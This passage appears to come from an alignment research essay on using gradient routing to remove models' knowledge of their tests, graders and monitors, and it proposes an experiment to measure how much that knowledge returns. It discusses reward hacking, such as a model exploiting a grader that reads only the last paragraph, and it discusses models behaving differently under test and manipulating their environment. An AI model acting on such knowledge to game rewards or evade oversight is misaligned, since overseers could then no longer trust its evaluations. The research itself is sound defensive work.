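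A commenter on a LessWrong post about GRAM by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues raised the same problem, asking whether the method would remain useful once models can keep learning and re-derive whatever is missing. Someone replied that the question applies equally to data filtering and argued that both would still help. If a user gave a model a huge amount of virology to reason from, the developer of a closed model could monitor the input and intervene before the model produced dangerous instructions. Re-deriving the knowledge would also take more computation than remembering it, since the model might need to read millions of tokens first.

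Neither argument works as well for situational knowledge. The inference about ratings and tests takes three sentences, so the extra computation is negligible. A monitor that flagged every input about training or testing models would flag most of a research assistant's work. If the model also kept learning from its work after deployment, its parameters could store the conclusions, and the developer would have to continue routing or filtering for as long as the model was in use.

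A model can infer that safety tests probably exist, but not that one particular test always mentions a lighthouse and rewards answers of exactly three sentences. It has to learn arbitrary details like these from text, which a developer can label. This is another reason to choose a narrow target, although a capable model might guess the general design of a test from published research.

### Routing during post-training

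Developers can use gradient masks in fine-tuning as well as in pretraining. Shilov and colleagues cite a related method, Redirection for Erasing Memory, which moves unwanted knowledge into newly added neurons after training. Ward and colleagues use gradient routing during post-training. They train two sets of added neurons, then keep one and delete the other.

A developer could adapt this for the research assistant by freezing the pretrained network with its situational module on and training two new sets of parameters, one of them disposable. Ordinary machine learning text would train both sets, while labelled passages about the model's situation would train only the disposable one. The developer would then delete the disposable set and the original module. One drawback is that the frozen module couldn't improve its knowledge of old facts, so the disposable set would have to learn whatever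 the module had missed.

Reinforcement learning complicates the choice of order. Suppose the situational module contains the fact that a grader reads only the last paragraph of each answer. With the module on, the model can earn reward by polishing the last paragraph and neglecting the rest. Unless the developer flags these answers, training on them also updates the shared parameters. Deleting the module would then remove the fact about the grader but could leave the model's habit of neglecting everything before the last paragraph.

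Deleting the module before reinforcement learning would avoid this. *Selective modularity* offers an argument for doing so. Suppose a model without situational awareness stumbles on a way to manipulate its environment and gets a high reward. Training will reinforce what it did, but the model lacks the concepts needed to learn a general tendency to gain control over its environment. The episode might then act as noise in training. The argument is speculative and assumes that the model doesn't acquire those concepts from the fine-tuning or from experience.

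A reasonable sequence would therefore be to fine-tune on machine learning documents with the module on, delete the module, and only then begin reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could still teach the model about its situation. Berglund and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for accurate statements about itself, though they think it is unclear how much new knowledge models gain this way.

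If the developer had to keep the module on during reinforcement learning, a monitor could flag answers in which the model discussed its graders and route them to the disposable neurons. Ward and colleagues propose several mechanisms, one of which would help here. Once a model earns reward through flagged cheating, it has less to gain from unflagged kinds, so fewer appear in training. But their method can fail when the model cheats so consistently that it never produces the intended behaviour, because there is then nothing useful to reinforce.

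Experiments on removing text about AI haven't tested this stage either. Tice and colleagues trained their models to follow instructions and preferences but didn't try reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers or training aimed at reasoning, both now common at frontier laboratories. They leave open whether the effects of their pretraining data would last through more extensive post-training.

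### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test would compare several ways of removing the same facts, then fine-tune every model on the same machine learning corpus. As in the retraining test suggested earlier, researchers could use several hundred invented facts about fictional safety tests and monitoring systems. They would divide these facts into four groups:

| Group | Pretraining target text | Machine learning corpus | What recovery would show |
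|---|---|---|---|
| Restated | States the fact | States the fact | Learning from the new text |
| Implied | States the fact | Gives only premises | Inference |
| Absent | States the fact | Omits the fact and its premises | Revived traces |
| New | Omits the fact | States the fact | Learning something pretraining didn't cover |

The model could also recover implied facts from traces, so researchers should compare its recovery of those facts with its recovery of absent ones. To imitate a real classifier, they should leave about a fifth of the relevant passages unlabelled in both stages, including some whole kinds of text, such as fiction.

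Five models would go through the fine-tuning:

| Model | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Without labelled target text | Ordinary | None |
| Unlearned | All text, followed by RMU | Ordinary | None |
| Delete-first | Routed | Ordinary | Before fine-tuning |
| Delete-last | Routed | Module on, no masks | After fine-tuning |
| Continued routing | Routed | Module on, masks for labelled passages | After fine-tuning |

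The last three should start from the same routed model, so differences between pretraining runs can't affect the comparison. In the delete-last and continued-routing models, a small, hand-checked part of the machine learning corpus should train the network with its module off.

Two further runs are needed. The first uses an ordinary model that keeps everything, because fine-tuning can erode knowledge by itself. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, a model lost 24 of the 43 pairs of terms and code numbers it had known before fine-tuning, and pairs in the fine-tuning data were 90% less likely to be lost. The second run uses another filtered model, whose fine-tuning corpus also lacks the labelled passages. If this model did as well as continued routing, the developer could filter both corpora instead.

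The main measure would be the share of each group of facts that the fine-tuning brings back:

recovered share = (A_after − A_before) / (A_ordinary − A_before)

A_before is a model's accuracy just before fine-tuning, with its module deleted if it has one. A_after is its accuracy in its final form, and A_ordinary is the ordinary model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. If a model's accuracy rises from 28% to 40% and the ordinary model scores 76%, the recovered share is 12/48, or 25%.

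Researchers should also check whether the models act on the invented facts without a reminder, and whether they behave differently in tests than in apparent real use. *Me, Myself, and AI* introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, which could add a broader measure. Some of its more than 13,000 questions require a model to follow instructions that depend on knowing about itself. To measure usefulness, researchers could have the models debug training code and answer questions about machine learning papers they have never seen.

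Several outcomes would be informative:

- If delete-first recovers many more absent facts than the filtered model does, routing left traces that filtering didn't.
- If delete-last recovers few restated facts but many new ones, the order protects old removals and masks are still necessary.
- If every model recovers implied facts equally well, routing can't prevent inference from machine learning knowledge.
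- If continued routing recovers few facts but performs much worse at machine learning, the module has taken useful knowledge with it.

Continued routing might count as a convincing success if the recovered share were below 10% on restated, absent and new facts, and machine learning scores were within two points of the ordinary model's. It would also have to beat the model whose developers filtered both corpora. Telling small differences from chance would take at least three runs with different random seeds.

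The full experiment would require pretraining several models with billions of parameters. A pilot could instead use Roland and colleagues' published code to train small GRAM models with a virology module, then fine-tune them on ordinary biology papers, deleting the module before fine-tuning in some models and after it in others. Virology is related to biology roughly as situational knowledge is to machine learning. If knowledge of virology came back quickly even when the module stayed on during fine-tuning, there would be little reason to expect situational knowledge to stay removed.
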